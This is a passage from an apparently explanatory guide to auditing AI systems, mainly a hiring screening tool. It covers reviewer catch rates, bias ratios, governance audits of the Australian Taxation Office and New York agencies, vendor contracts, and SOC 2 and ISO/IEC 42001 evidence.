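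The result depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. If the recruiters caught 16 of 20 obvious errors and 6 of 20 subtle ones, they would still have caught 22 in total. But if most of the tool's real errors are subtle, the catch rate in ordinary work would be closer to 30%. The tool's own past errors are therefore the best source of test cases.

How often errors appear also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The trust-building stage is realistic, since people usually come to rely on a tool after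 it has worked for a while. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and reviewers who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. The invented employer's auditor can spread the planted applications over 20 working days, with two errors and two correct rejections a day. That would raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 5% to only about 6.5%.

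The auditor can also estimate the catch rate without planting errors. The blind re-screening found 20 wrong recommendations in a sample of 400, and the log records whether the original recruiters reversed them. If they had reversed 11, the catch rate would again be 55%, with a wider interval of about 34% to 74%. These errors occurred in real use, so the two methods are a useful check on each other. The employer should also contact the nine people it wrongly rejected because recruiters missed the error.

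### Planting errors without causing harm

The auditor should never change a real applicant's recommendation to create a test case, because the applicant would lose out if the recruiter missed the change. Planted applications need a marker, hidden from recruiters, that stops the software from sending emails or booking interviews and removes the planted cases from the hiring statistics. One trial application will show whether this works. Reusing real applications also raises data protection questions, and a distinctive career can identify someone even after the auditor changes the name. Invented applications avoid this problem but may be less realistic.

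Planting errors in some kinds of live work is too dangerous. If an auditor put the wrong drug into a real patient's note and the doctor missed it, the patient might receive that drug. Auditors should use simulated patients in a separate copy of the system to test whether doctors catch such errors.

The employer can tell the recruiters, and any staff representatives, that it will run tests during the year, without saying when. The notice may make everyone slightly more careful, but secret testing could damage the trust that makes people willing to report mistakes. The results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or job. With four recruiters, each would see about ten planted errors. If a recruiter caught five, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from 24% to 76%, which is too wide for the auditor to rank the recruiters fairly.

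Airport security already uses planted errors routinely. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threat items to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. Immediate feedback helps train screeners and keeps them alert, but during an audit it would change the behaviour the auditor is measuring, so recruiters should get their feedback at the end. If they miss nearly all of the first 15 planted errors, however, the auditor should tell the employer immediately, because real applicants are going through the same review.

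### How review can widen or narrow a gap

Reviewers can correct hundreds of errors and still leave the overall outcome less equal. The tool's own selection rates gave an impact ratio of 0.77. Suppose that 700 of the 825 applicants whom the recruiters restore are from group A and 125 are from group B:

| Group | Applicants | Passed by the tool | Restored by recruiters | Selection rate after review |
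|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35,000 | 15,050 | 700 | 45.0% |
| B | 15,000 | 4,950 | 125 | 33.8% |

The impact ratio falls to 0.75. This is a reason to examine how recruiters choose whom to restore, but not to abolish the review, because nobody in group B is worse off than under the tool's recommendations alone and 125 people are better off. If the tool's errors were spread evenly over the two groups' recommended rejections, about 1,000 would be in group A and 500 in group B, so recruiters would have caught 70% of the errors in group A but only 25% in group B. The same number of restorations, with 275 from group A and 550 from group B, would have narrowed the gap and raised the ratio to 0.84.

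The auditor should repeat the calculation for each type of job, for the same reasons as with the tool's own ratio. Planted applications can also test for bias more directly. The auditor gives two sets of applications the same qualifications but different signs of group membership, then compares how often recruiters restore applications from each set.

Human oversight can also improve on a tool's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 candidates, and recruiters could use the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1.00 would mean equal rates. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top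 recommendations and 0.79 for the candidates recruiters chose to contact from the list. It was 0.85 after recruiters added candidates from their own searches. When recruiters skipped the list and relied only on their own searches, the ratio was 0.81.

The first improvement, from 0.71 to 0.79, is the most relevant to the invented employer because it came from people judging a tool's output. The comparison with recruiters who skipped the list is weaker evidence because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two sets of jobs may have differed. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company doesn't know who was eventually hired, and the study measured the balance between women and men but didn't measure whether recruiters caught errors.

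Working conditions may explain part of the good result. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, who were free to ignore the software and search for someone else. They typically viewed 84 people for each vacancy and contacted about 20. The invented employer's recruiters have two minutes for each application and can only confirm or reverse a rejection.

### Staff use of unapproved AI tools

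If a recruiter pastes an application into a public chatbot and reads only its summary, the human review partly becomes a second automated check. The chatbot might leave out the same unusual qualification that the screening tool undervalued. The recruiter's sign-off would still look normal, and the time spent on the review might too.

The employer's network logs can show which work computers connected to known AI services, and when. If a recruiter's computer connected to the chatbot after they opened an application and before they signed it off, that suggests they used it for that review. Lists of browser extensions and records of staff signing in to outside services with work accounts can reveal other tools. But a connection doesn't prove that anyone pasted in personal data, and the network logs won't include a recruiter's own phone and may miss AI features inside approved software. Because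 browsing records are sensitive, the auditor should search only for AI services, replace staff names with codes and make sure staff know about the monitoring.

An anonymous survey can find some of the AI use that the logs miss. It works best with specific questions that don't sound like accusations, such as "In the past month, which of these tools have you used to summarise an application?" A survey of four recruiters wouldn't be anonymous, so the employer would have to include other people who handle applications. Suppose it surveys 100 people, 80 reply, and 24 of those say they have used an unapproved tool. If the answers are honest and the logs show only 12 people connecting to such a tool, at least 12 others have used one without appearing in the logs. The 20 who didn't reply may include some of the heaviest users.

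Staff may still not trust a promise of anonymity. With randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but about half the group will say "yes" because of it. If *y* is the share who answer "yes", the estimated share whose true answer is "yes" is 2*y* − 1. With 62 "yes" answers from 100 people, the estimate is 24%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 43%. The extra privacy makes the estimate much less precise, so the method is better suited to a large workforce.

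The auditor should also ask why people use these tools. Recruiters who have two minutes for a review that takes ten have a reason to want a summary. If the employer blocks the chatbot without giving them more time, some will probably use one on their phones, and others will read less of each application.

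## Testing the rules and how decisions are made

The recruiters have two minutes for each application because other people bought the tool, set its cut-off score and decided how many recruiters to employ. The auditor reconstructs how those decisions were made and compares the written rules with what happened to applicants.

### Tracing a rule from obligation to outcome

Organisations usually put an obligation into practice in stages. Managers turn it into a policy, a procedure sets out how staff should carry out the policy, records show what staff did, and the outcome is what the protected person receives. The auditor compares each stage with the next, because the remedy depends on where the failure occurs.

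Take the invented employer's public promise of a second human review within ten working days. Suppose 400 rejected applicants asked for one last year. The auditor might find any of these breaks:

| Link | What the auditor finds | Type of break |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to policy | The HR policy allows 20 working days instead of ten | Missing or weaker rule |
| Policy to procedure | Nobody has told staff what to do with requests that arrive by email | No workable instructions |
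| Procedure to record | The log shows no reply to 30 of the 400 requests | Work not done, or done but not recorded |
| Record to outcome | The log marks a request "reviewed", but the recruiter only sent the rejection letter again | False or empty record |

The auditor can't classify the missing replies without more work, such as writing to the 30 applicants to ask whether they heard back. If 25 did, the employer mainly has a record-keeping problem, whereas if none did, it broke its promise to all 30.

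The outcome can also be bad even when every link holds. If second reviewers read the first recruiter's reasons and nearly always agree with them, applicants may get their reviews on time, but the reviews may correct almost nothing. In that case the rule itself is badly designed, and better record-keeping won't help.

The auditor should also trace backwards from outcomes, such as complaints, because that exposes failures that the records hide.

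### The audit of the Australian Taxation Office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audits federal bodies on behalf of Parliament. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (February 2025) is one of the most detailed public audits of how an organisation governs its AI. ANAO assessed whether the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had effective governance arrangements for adopting AI, effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models, and effective monitoring, evaluation and reporting. It found the ATO "partly effective" on all three.

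The ATO had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. Most helped it estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claims were wrong, or compare tax agents. None made fully automated decisions, but 13 triggered automated actions, such as sending a taxpayer a prompt or selecting a case for compliance action. ANAO examined in detail the 14 models that the ATO had deployed since July 2023, and looked separately at those that assess claims for work-related expenses. The auditors read emails and other documents, met staff, walked through systems and analysed selected models. The audit cost about A$893,000.

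The audit's best-known figure is that 74% of the models in production (32 of 43) had no completed data ethics assessment. In these assessments, staff check a project against the ATO's ethics principles and plan how to reduce any risks. Since January 2022, however, the ATO had required them only for new or significantly changed work, so the 74% isn't the rate at which it broke its own rule. Of the 22 models introduced after that date, 12 had no assessment. The ATO considered two older models to have changed significantly, and neither had been assessed. On the ATO's reading, it broke the rule for 14 of 24 models, or 58%. ANAO thought this reading too generous, since the ATO's guidance counted any change or update to a model or its data as significant.

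The process had failed at more than one point, and a finding that staff had ignored the rule would have left out much of this. The policy was clear, but the ATO had recognised in August 2021 that its assessment forms didn't suit AI models, and it didn't release a revised version until August 2024. Nobody monitored whether staff completed the assessments. The ethics team asked the data scientists for an update on the work-related expenses models in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and got no response.

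ANAO also found no evidence of structured and regular monitoring of the models in production. Only one of the 14 it examined had technical performance measures. The ATO said that such measures were difficult to develop for ten of the others, which look for patterns in data without labelled answers. That difficulty is real, but it doesn't explain why the ATO couldn't show that it monitored practical effects, such as staff hours saved or revenue collected, for any of the 14.

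Where the ATO did measure outcomes, the figures were hard to interpret. For its main work-related expenses model, it reported that 97.86% of closed cases led to a change in at least one claim. In its regular reports, the ATO didn't compare this figure with the results from before the model, although it had recorded them. The figure also excludes incorrect claims that the model never flagged.

The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations:

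1. Bring the way it carries out its AI strategy into line with its own project rules.
2. Define who is accountable for AI, including for each model and system.
3. Review the risk that it misuses data, and update the controls that relate to AI.
4. Complete the missing ethics assessments and monitor compliance.
5. Write and apply procedures for designing, developing, deploying and assuring models.
6. Measure whether the AI strategy works.
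7. Keep records that support transparency and accountability.

### Reconstructing the decisions

Rules cover what people expected to happen repeatedly. Many of the choices that matter most in a deployment happen once, so the auditor reconstructs them individually from emails, minutes, system records and interviews. At the invented employer, the results might look like this:

| Decision | Who decided | On what information | Could anyone refuse? |
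|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to deploy the tool | The HR director | A vendor demonstration, with no test on the employer's own applications | No; the data protection officer saw the contract after the director had signed it |
| Change of purpose: using the scores to choose staff for promotion | A department manager | A colleague's suggestion | No; nobody else had to approve it |
| Change to the model or prompt: a new instruction to favour recent experience | A system administrator | One hiring manager's complaint | No; the administrator approved the change alone |
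| Exception: sending a week's 600 rejections without review | The head of recruitment | The holiday rota | Yes; the legal team had to agree, and did |
| Decision to stop: whether to suspend the tool after complaints | Nobody | Three teams each held some of the complaints | Nobody had clear authority to suspend it |

A prompt is the written instruction that steers a generative model. Changing one sentence in a prompt can alter who gets rejected, yet staff may not think of the edit as a software change and may leave no record of it. The auditor should ask for the old and new wording, and for the results of any tests run before the new version went live.

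The ATO audit shows how each type of decision can go wrong in a large organisation that has plenty of committees.

Someone in the relevant business area had approved each of the 14 models for deployment. An auditor who checked only for approval would have missed two gaps: the ATO couldn't show that future users had tested any of the models, and it couldn't show that it had set technical benchmarks for deployment.

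The ATO supplied 33 design documents, and 15 had no evidence of approval, although staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before deployment. The ATO explained that staff finalise these documents when they deliver a model, and that they may record updates elsewhere. That may well be true of some, but the checklists aren't evidence of approval, because staff signed the same statement for documents with and without other evidence of approval.

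To detect a change of purpose, an auditor needs a record of the original purpose. The ATO's list of models gave their names and when they ran, but not what each was for, what data it used or how much it automated. The list didn't cover other AI systems. In September 2024 the ATO told ANAO that it had disclosed every use of AI. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. In January 2025 it told ANAO that it was also still using commercial software with AI features.

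**Changes to a model.** ANAO saw cases of staff reviewing their own code changes. For two of the 14 models, the ATO hadn't separated the people who built the software from those who deployed it. It had also deployed all 14 as "standard changes", a category for low-risk, repeatable work that staff can do under a template approved in advance. ANAO found no evidence that the responsible board had approved the templates, and the ATO hadn't reviewed them each year as its policy required. Advance approval makes sense for routine work such as restarting a server, but it is much harder to justify for a new model that may change whom the ATO investigates.

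The ATO authorised its data scientists' model-building platform on the condition that staff would complete certain security checks. Staff started using the platform before finishing the checks, and by June 2024 they had neither completed nor scheduled the rest. Temporary permissions easily become permanent in this way. An auditor can list every conditional approval and check whether each has an expiry date and a responsible person, and whether anyone has reviewed it since.

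The ATO retired two models during the period, but it hadn't defined how badly a model would have to perform before someone retrained or withdrew it. Without a threshold, a failing model can stay in use because nobody raises the subject, and the auditor will have no decision to reconstruct.

The hardest question to answer from documents is whether anyone could refuse a proposal. The ATO's ethics team could give advice and escalate problems. A review panel set up in November 2021 to settle difficult cases had never met by April 2024. With so many assessments missing, difficult cases probably weren't reaching the panel, though perhaps no case needed it. The ATO's process for approving public generative AI tools was better designed because a senior official had to sponsor each application, one group reviewed it, and a more senior group could reject it. As with a safety framework, the auditor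 should look for a proposal that someone blocked or delayed under either process.

### What ANAO did not test, and what has changed

In the foreword, the Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, described the audit as a first step, with ANAO concentrating on governance while it developed the ability to test more deeply how AI tools operate. ANAO published no error rates or bias measurements of its own. It found no evidence that the ATO had assessed bias while developing the 14 models. Readers can conclude that the ATO was poorly placed to know whether its models were accurate and fair, but they can't tell from the audit whether the models were accurate or fair.

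Progress since then is only partly visible. The ATO planned to finish an AI policy in 2024, then moved the date to December 2025. In a public statement updated on 27 February 2026, it wrote that it would release a standalone policy soon. ANU Cybernetics' *ATO AI transparency statement*, a page that tracks revisions to the statement, shows the same promise after a revision on 1 May 2026. The ATO already has rules that limit staff to approved tools for approved uses.

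In *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, Watson (2026), the ATO's Chief Data Officer, described seven priority uses of AI, chosen partly so that the ATO could establish clear ownership and build in ethics checks. He also said the ATO shouldn't deploy AI that it can't explain, defend or audit. Because this commitment is public, a future auditor could use it as a criterion.

Watson said that software that sorts taxpayers' receipts saves human auditors time. ANAO had reported that a draft evaluation of the 2022 tax season found no significant reduction in processing times, and Watson gave no newer measurement. Neither the speech nor the statement says how many models now have ethics assessments, which would be the simplest sign of progress. ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists the ATO's data governance as a possible subject for another audit.

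### Four agencies in New York State

In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose staff later examined the enforcement of New York City's hiring law, published an audit of AI governance in the state government. It covered the state's central AI policy and four agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments responsible for prisons, motor vehicles and transportation (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025). The agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls. The Comptroller concluded that guidance was insufficient and that agencies might therefore use AI irresponsibly.

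The eight-page state policy had two sentences on bias, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The state had no inventory and little training. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), a local news report, adds that of the four agencies, only the Department of Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring review, and it had no procedures to enforce that policy. In the terms used above, the break was between policy and procedure at the Department of Motor Vehicles and between obligation and policy at the other three agencies. The Comptroller made seven recommendations, and the Department of Motor Vehicles disputed some of the findings.

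Comparing the two audits shows that clearer rules can lead to worse-looking results. ANAO could publish a figure as damaging as 74% because the ATO had adopted a specific rule and kept a list of the models it applied to. When a government has a vague policy and no inventory, auditors cannot count breaches, so the audit may sound milder even when the controls are weaker. Auditors should therefore treat a missing rule as at least as serious a finding as a broken one, and avoid ranking organisations by the number of breaches.

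The state revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the Comptroller's findings, according to News From The States. The Comptroller had also predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some uses of AI, and later reporting found gaps in it. In New York City, a follow-up in August 2026 found that the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

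### Procedures that an AI wrote

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, in order to comply with FDA rules. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cites the company for failing to review these documents. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

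The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which the law requires. Process validation means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

An auditor who only checked whether staff followed Purolea's procedures could have missed this failure, because the procedures left out the rule. The auditor has to start from the law and look for the matching procedure. The same applies if the invented employer asks a chatbot to turn the EU AI Act into instructions for recruiters. If the instructions cover eight of the nine deployer duties listed earlier but leave out telling applicants about the tool, recruiters could follow them perfectly and the employer would still fail to inform 50,000 people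 a year once the duty applies.

The letter is weaker evidence about how much harm the AI did. Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. A company with these problems might well have skipped validation even if it hadn't used AI. The FDA didn't identify a particular mistake in the AI-written documents, and the link between the AI and the missing validation is based on the company's own account.

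The FDA did not object to AI drafting itself, and *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who made the same point. The company had already stopped production. The FDA wrote that if the company resumed and used AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear the output. If the reviewer changed nothing in forty pages, an auditor should check a few of the requirements independently.

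### The objection that governance audits reward paperwork

This kind of audit can favour organisations that are good at producing documents. The ATO could complete all 32 missing ethics assessments, cutting the share missing from 74% to zero, without changing any models. Staff who fill in forms for an auditor also have less time to test the system.

The ATO audit gives the objection some support. In December 2024, two months before ANAO reported, the ATO completed an ethics assessment for its work-related expenses models, the first of which it had deployed in 2021. That month it also carried out overdue reviews of two AI-related risks that it had rated above its tolerance. ANAO listed these among the improvements it observed, but said it wasn't clear whether the audit had prompted them. ANAO also didn't check whether the ATO had carried them out properly.

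Without records, people often can't find an error or work out whom it affected. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) hadn't documented why it gave certain criteria the weights it did in some of its work-related expenses models. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) noted that the ATO might be able to reproduce a result but have trouble explaining it. If a taxpayer complained that a model had treated them unfairly, staff would have to guess whether the weighting was deliberate. In March 2022, the ATO's internal auditors reported that they had identified gaps in its AI governance and given advice, but the ATO couldn't find that advice when ANAO asked for it.

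A missing record can greatly increase the number of decisions that need rechecking. Suppose a recruiter at the invented employer notices that the tool has been undervaluing part-time work, and the cause turns out to be a change to its prompt. If the change log dates the change to 100 working days ago, the employer has to recheck about 12,000 recommended rejections. Without a date, it has to recheck the whole year's 30,000 or leave some of the affected applicants without a remedy.

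Records are worth keeping when they help people find and correct errors, but not every form does. The auditor can check which ones help by choosing a past decision and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from the records alone. If a form has never changed a decision and nobody would need it to trace an error or establish who was responsible, the auditor can recommend abolishing it so that staff can spend the time on testing.

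## Auditing vendors and the systems they supply

The hypothetical employer chose its screening tool but can't see most of what happens inside it. Several outside companies build and run the tool, and any of them can change something that affects applicants. The auditor has to establish what these companies do, what they have promised, and what the employer can check without their help.

### Mapping the supply chain

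The auditor can ask each supplier which other companies it depends on, then compare the answers with invoices, data-processing agreements and network records. At the employer, the result might look like this:

| Supplier | What it supplies | Controls it should own |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model that reads applications | Testing each version, and announcing changes and withdrawals |
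| Product vendor | The scoring software built on that model | Testing accuracy and bias, and telling customers about updates |
| Cloud host | The servers | Physical security, backups, and keeping customers' data apart |
| Data supplier | The lists of job titles and qualifications that the tool uses | Keeping the lists correct and up to date |
| Integrator | The connection between the online form and the tool | Checking that every answer arrives intact |

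The employer itself owns the cut-off score, the recruiters' accounts and the human review.

Some controls are missed because no company is responsible for them. Suppose HR adds a question about licences to the online form, but the connection doesn't pass the answers to the tool. Nobody catches the fault because the integrator's contract ended after installation, the vendor tests only its own software, and HR assumes one of them checked. The employer can also miss a model change if the developer tells the product vendor but nobody tells the employer. To find these gaps, the auditor can pick a possible harm and ask each company for the record of the check that should prevent it. If each company names another, nobody is responsible for the control, and the employer will usually have to take it on.

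Supply chains also contain companies that customers have never heard of. LiteLLM makes a gateway that gives software developers access to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026, two releases of its software contained code that stole passwords and other credentials, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in its release process. The malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes.

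Strike Graph's *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain* links the stolen credentials to a breach at Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI companies. The attackers claimed to have about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Strike Graph sells compliance software, but the case still shows why a supplier map should include software components as well as paid suppliers. The auditor can ask the product vendor for a list of these components.

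### Contract terms and evidence of their use

A contract gives the employer rights, and the auditor checks whether anyone uses them.

| Term | What the wording should settle | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Right to audit | Whether the employer's auditor may inspect records and run tests, or must accept someone else's report | A past request and the vendor's response |
| Notice of model changes | Which changes count, and how many days' warning the vendor gives | Notices matched to release notes, with a record of what the employer did about each |
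| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, and whom the vendor tells | Past notices, or a test message to the named contact |
| Data use | Whether the vendor may train models on applications, and when it deletes them | Account settings and deletion records |
| Subcontractors | Who they are, and whether the employer can object to new ones | Dated lists, compared with the supplier map |
| Exit | How the vendor returns data, in what format, and when it deletes its copies | A trial export that other software can open |

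Suppose the vendor's release notes list nine updates during the year, but the employer received notice of only six. The vendor may reply that the contract requires notice only of "major" changes and that the other three were minor. A vendor may consider it minor to replace the underlying model if the screens stay the same, yet the new model could change who gets rejected. The contract should therefore require notice of model, prompt and scoring changes by name.

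A small employer often has to accept the vendor's standard terms. If the vendor refuses a right to audit, the auditor should record what nobody can check as a result, and the employer will depend more on its own tests.

### The MyCity audit

New York City's MyCity website was supposed to be a single place to apply for city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had spent more than $100 million on it through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. One vendor, Innovative Business Concepts, received $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents repeatedly over many months, but the office produced no evidence that the vendor had delivered them.

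The office replied that it had developed MyCity in stages and never intended the vendor to provide a final plan. Developing software in stages is reasonable, but the contracts listed the missing documents, and the office had never asked to remove any of them. Without them, the office couldn't show what it had paid for, though their absence doesn't prove that the vendor did no work. An auditor of any AI deployment can run the same test by choosing a few payments, asking to see what each one bought, and finding out who accepted it.

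The audit also covers MyCity's chatbot, which answers questions about running a business and, since March 2025, about other city services. The auditors asked it whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change its answers.

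The office claimed accuracy of over 95%, calculated as a share of the prompts its system recorded. When the Comptroller divided by the number of questions asked instead, the rate for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller reported 71% dissatisfaction among those who gave feedback. The office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, counting users who left no rating as satisfied. Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong.

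The Comptroller didn't calculate an error rate from the auditors' own questions or trace the chatbot's faults to a particular vendor. The audited office disagreed with all seven recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. It said it already did such testing, but supplied only a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

Vendors often respond to an auditor's questions about their controls with a SOC 2 report. The report contains a licensed accountant's opinion on those controls. It is not a certification, as Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. A report can cover any combination of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two vendors can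 therefore display the same badge after very different examinations. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a vendor doesn't have to address every "point of focus" in the official criteria, so controls may differ even within one category.

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how those controls operated over a period, so it is much more useful to an auditor who wants to know what happened.

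Suppose the employer's vendor sends a Type 2 report on security covering January to June, and the audit takes place in December. The auditor first checks that the report names the screening tool and not just another of the vendor's products. The report doesn't cover the months since June. The vendor may offer a letter stating that its controls haven't changed, but the letter is an unverified claim by the vendor.

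The auditor should next read the exceptions, which the accountant lists beside the tests and which can appear even when the overall opinion is favourable. If the accountant checked 25 former employees' accounts and found two still open, the share of all former employees' accounts still open could be from about 2% to 25%. The auditor should ask whether any of the open accounts gave access to applicants' data.

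The report may also exclude the cloud host and the model developer. The auditor then needs separate evidence about them, or at least evidence of how the vendor checks them. The opinion also usually assumes that customers operate certain controls themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. A favourable opinion on the vendor therefore does not protect an employer whose former recruiter can still log in.

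"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's own objectives. A tool could meet this criterion and still give wrong results, for example by applying its scoring rule perfectly to every application when the rule undervalues part-time work.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. A vendor's certificate is short, so the auditor needs the supporting documents.

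| What to check | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The named system and the categories examined | The activities and sites covered; a separate "statement of applicability" lists the vendor's chosen controls |
| Period | One date, or a period of months | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| Exceptions | Listed with the test results | Not on the certificate; ask for the audit report and any open nonconformities |
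| Excluded suppliers | Identified in the system description | Usually not listed; ask how the vendor assesses its suppliers |
| Controls the customer must run | Listed in the report | Not listed; look in the vendor's instructions |

A vendor could hold a certificate that covers how it uses AI in its own offices but not how it develops the screening tool. Even a certificate with the right scope applies to the management system rather than the tool itself. ISO (2025) treats product certification as a separate scheme in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers.

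Both documents are useful evidence about things the employer can't easily test, such as who at the vendor can read applicants' data. Neither contains the tool's error rate on this employer's applicants, its impact ratio or the effect of last night's update.

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. The final draft from ISO (2025) sets these requirements:

- **Independence:** Certifiers may not advise the companies they certify on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name.
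- **Competence:** Certifiers must define the knowledge each role needs, including knowledge of AI, the relevant law and the client's business. A team can combine the expertise of several people.
- **Time:** An annex sets out how to calculate the length of an audit.
- **Liability:** Certifiers need insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover.

The published standard seems to have kept the wording on conflicts of interest, since the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, quotes nearly identical text. The rules still leave one conflict, because the vendor chooses and pays its certifier.

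Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The British accreditation body, UKAS, has completed its pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001. The market is new, and BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, announced only in March 2026 that it was the first certifier accredited by all three of the American, British and Dutch bodies. An auditor should confirm with the accreditation body that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, and should ask the vendor for the names of those who helped it prepare for certification.

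### The allegations against Delve

These checks assume that someone did the work behind the document. Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and security certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, in which the auditors' conclusions had allegedly been written in advance.

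Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it doesn't carry out audits and that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. It also offered customers free re-audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. These remain allegations, and similar wording alone is weak evidence because honest auditors use templates too. Identical risk assessments and test results at very different companies would be much harder to explain.

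LiteLLM had used Delve for its earlier certification. After the malware incident, it announced that it would obtain new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence with another compliance company and independent auditors. Customers who had relied on the earlier evidence now had reason to doubt it, although the incident doesn't show that it was false, because attackers can also break into a company that an honest auditor has examined. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face legal exposure.

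Accountants had already noticed the broader problem. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, they describe software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours, and reports that are identical except for the client's logo. They advise customers to ask about sampling and the accountant's independence, and to check whether the tests suit the system. Heavy reliance on inquiry, the weakest of the evidence types described earlier, is another warning sign.

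A report may look convincing on its own. In May 2026 the AICPA told accountants who review other firms' work that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see a higher risk, they may select about five and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The invented employer can look for the same repetition on a smaller scale if several of its suppliers used the same accounting firm. Its auditor can also contact that firm directly to confirm that it issued the reports.

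Auditors also need to check vendors' own safety claims. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The courts have not yet decided whether the companies' claims were false. A deployer's auditor can ask a vendor for the test behind a safety claim without waiting for a court case.

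### The Information Commissioner's audits of recruitment tools

The ICO carried out voluntary audits of AI recruitment tool providers between August 2023 and May 2024. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports that the results, published on 6 November 2024, included 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes.

A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that many providers of AI recruitment tools monitored accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but some lacked accuracy testing. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) adds that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. An employer that bought such a tool could have broken the law without knowing the feature existed. Because the providers had volunteered,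 the results may understate the problems in the wider market.

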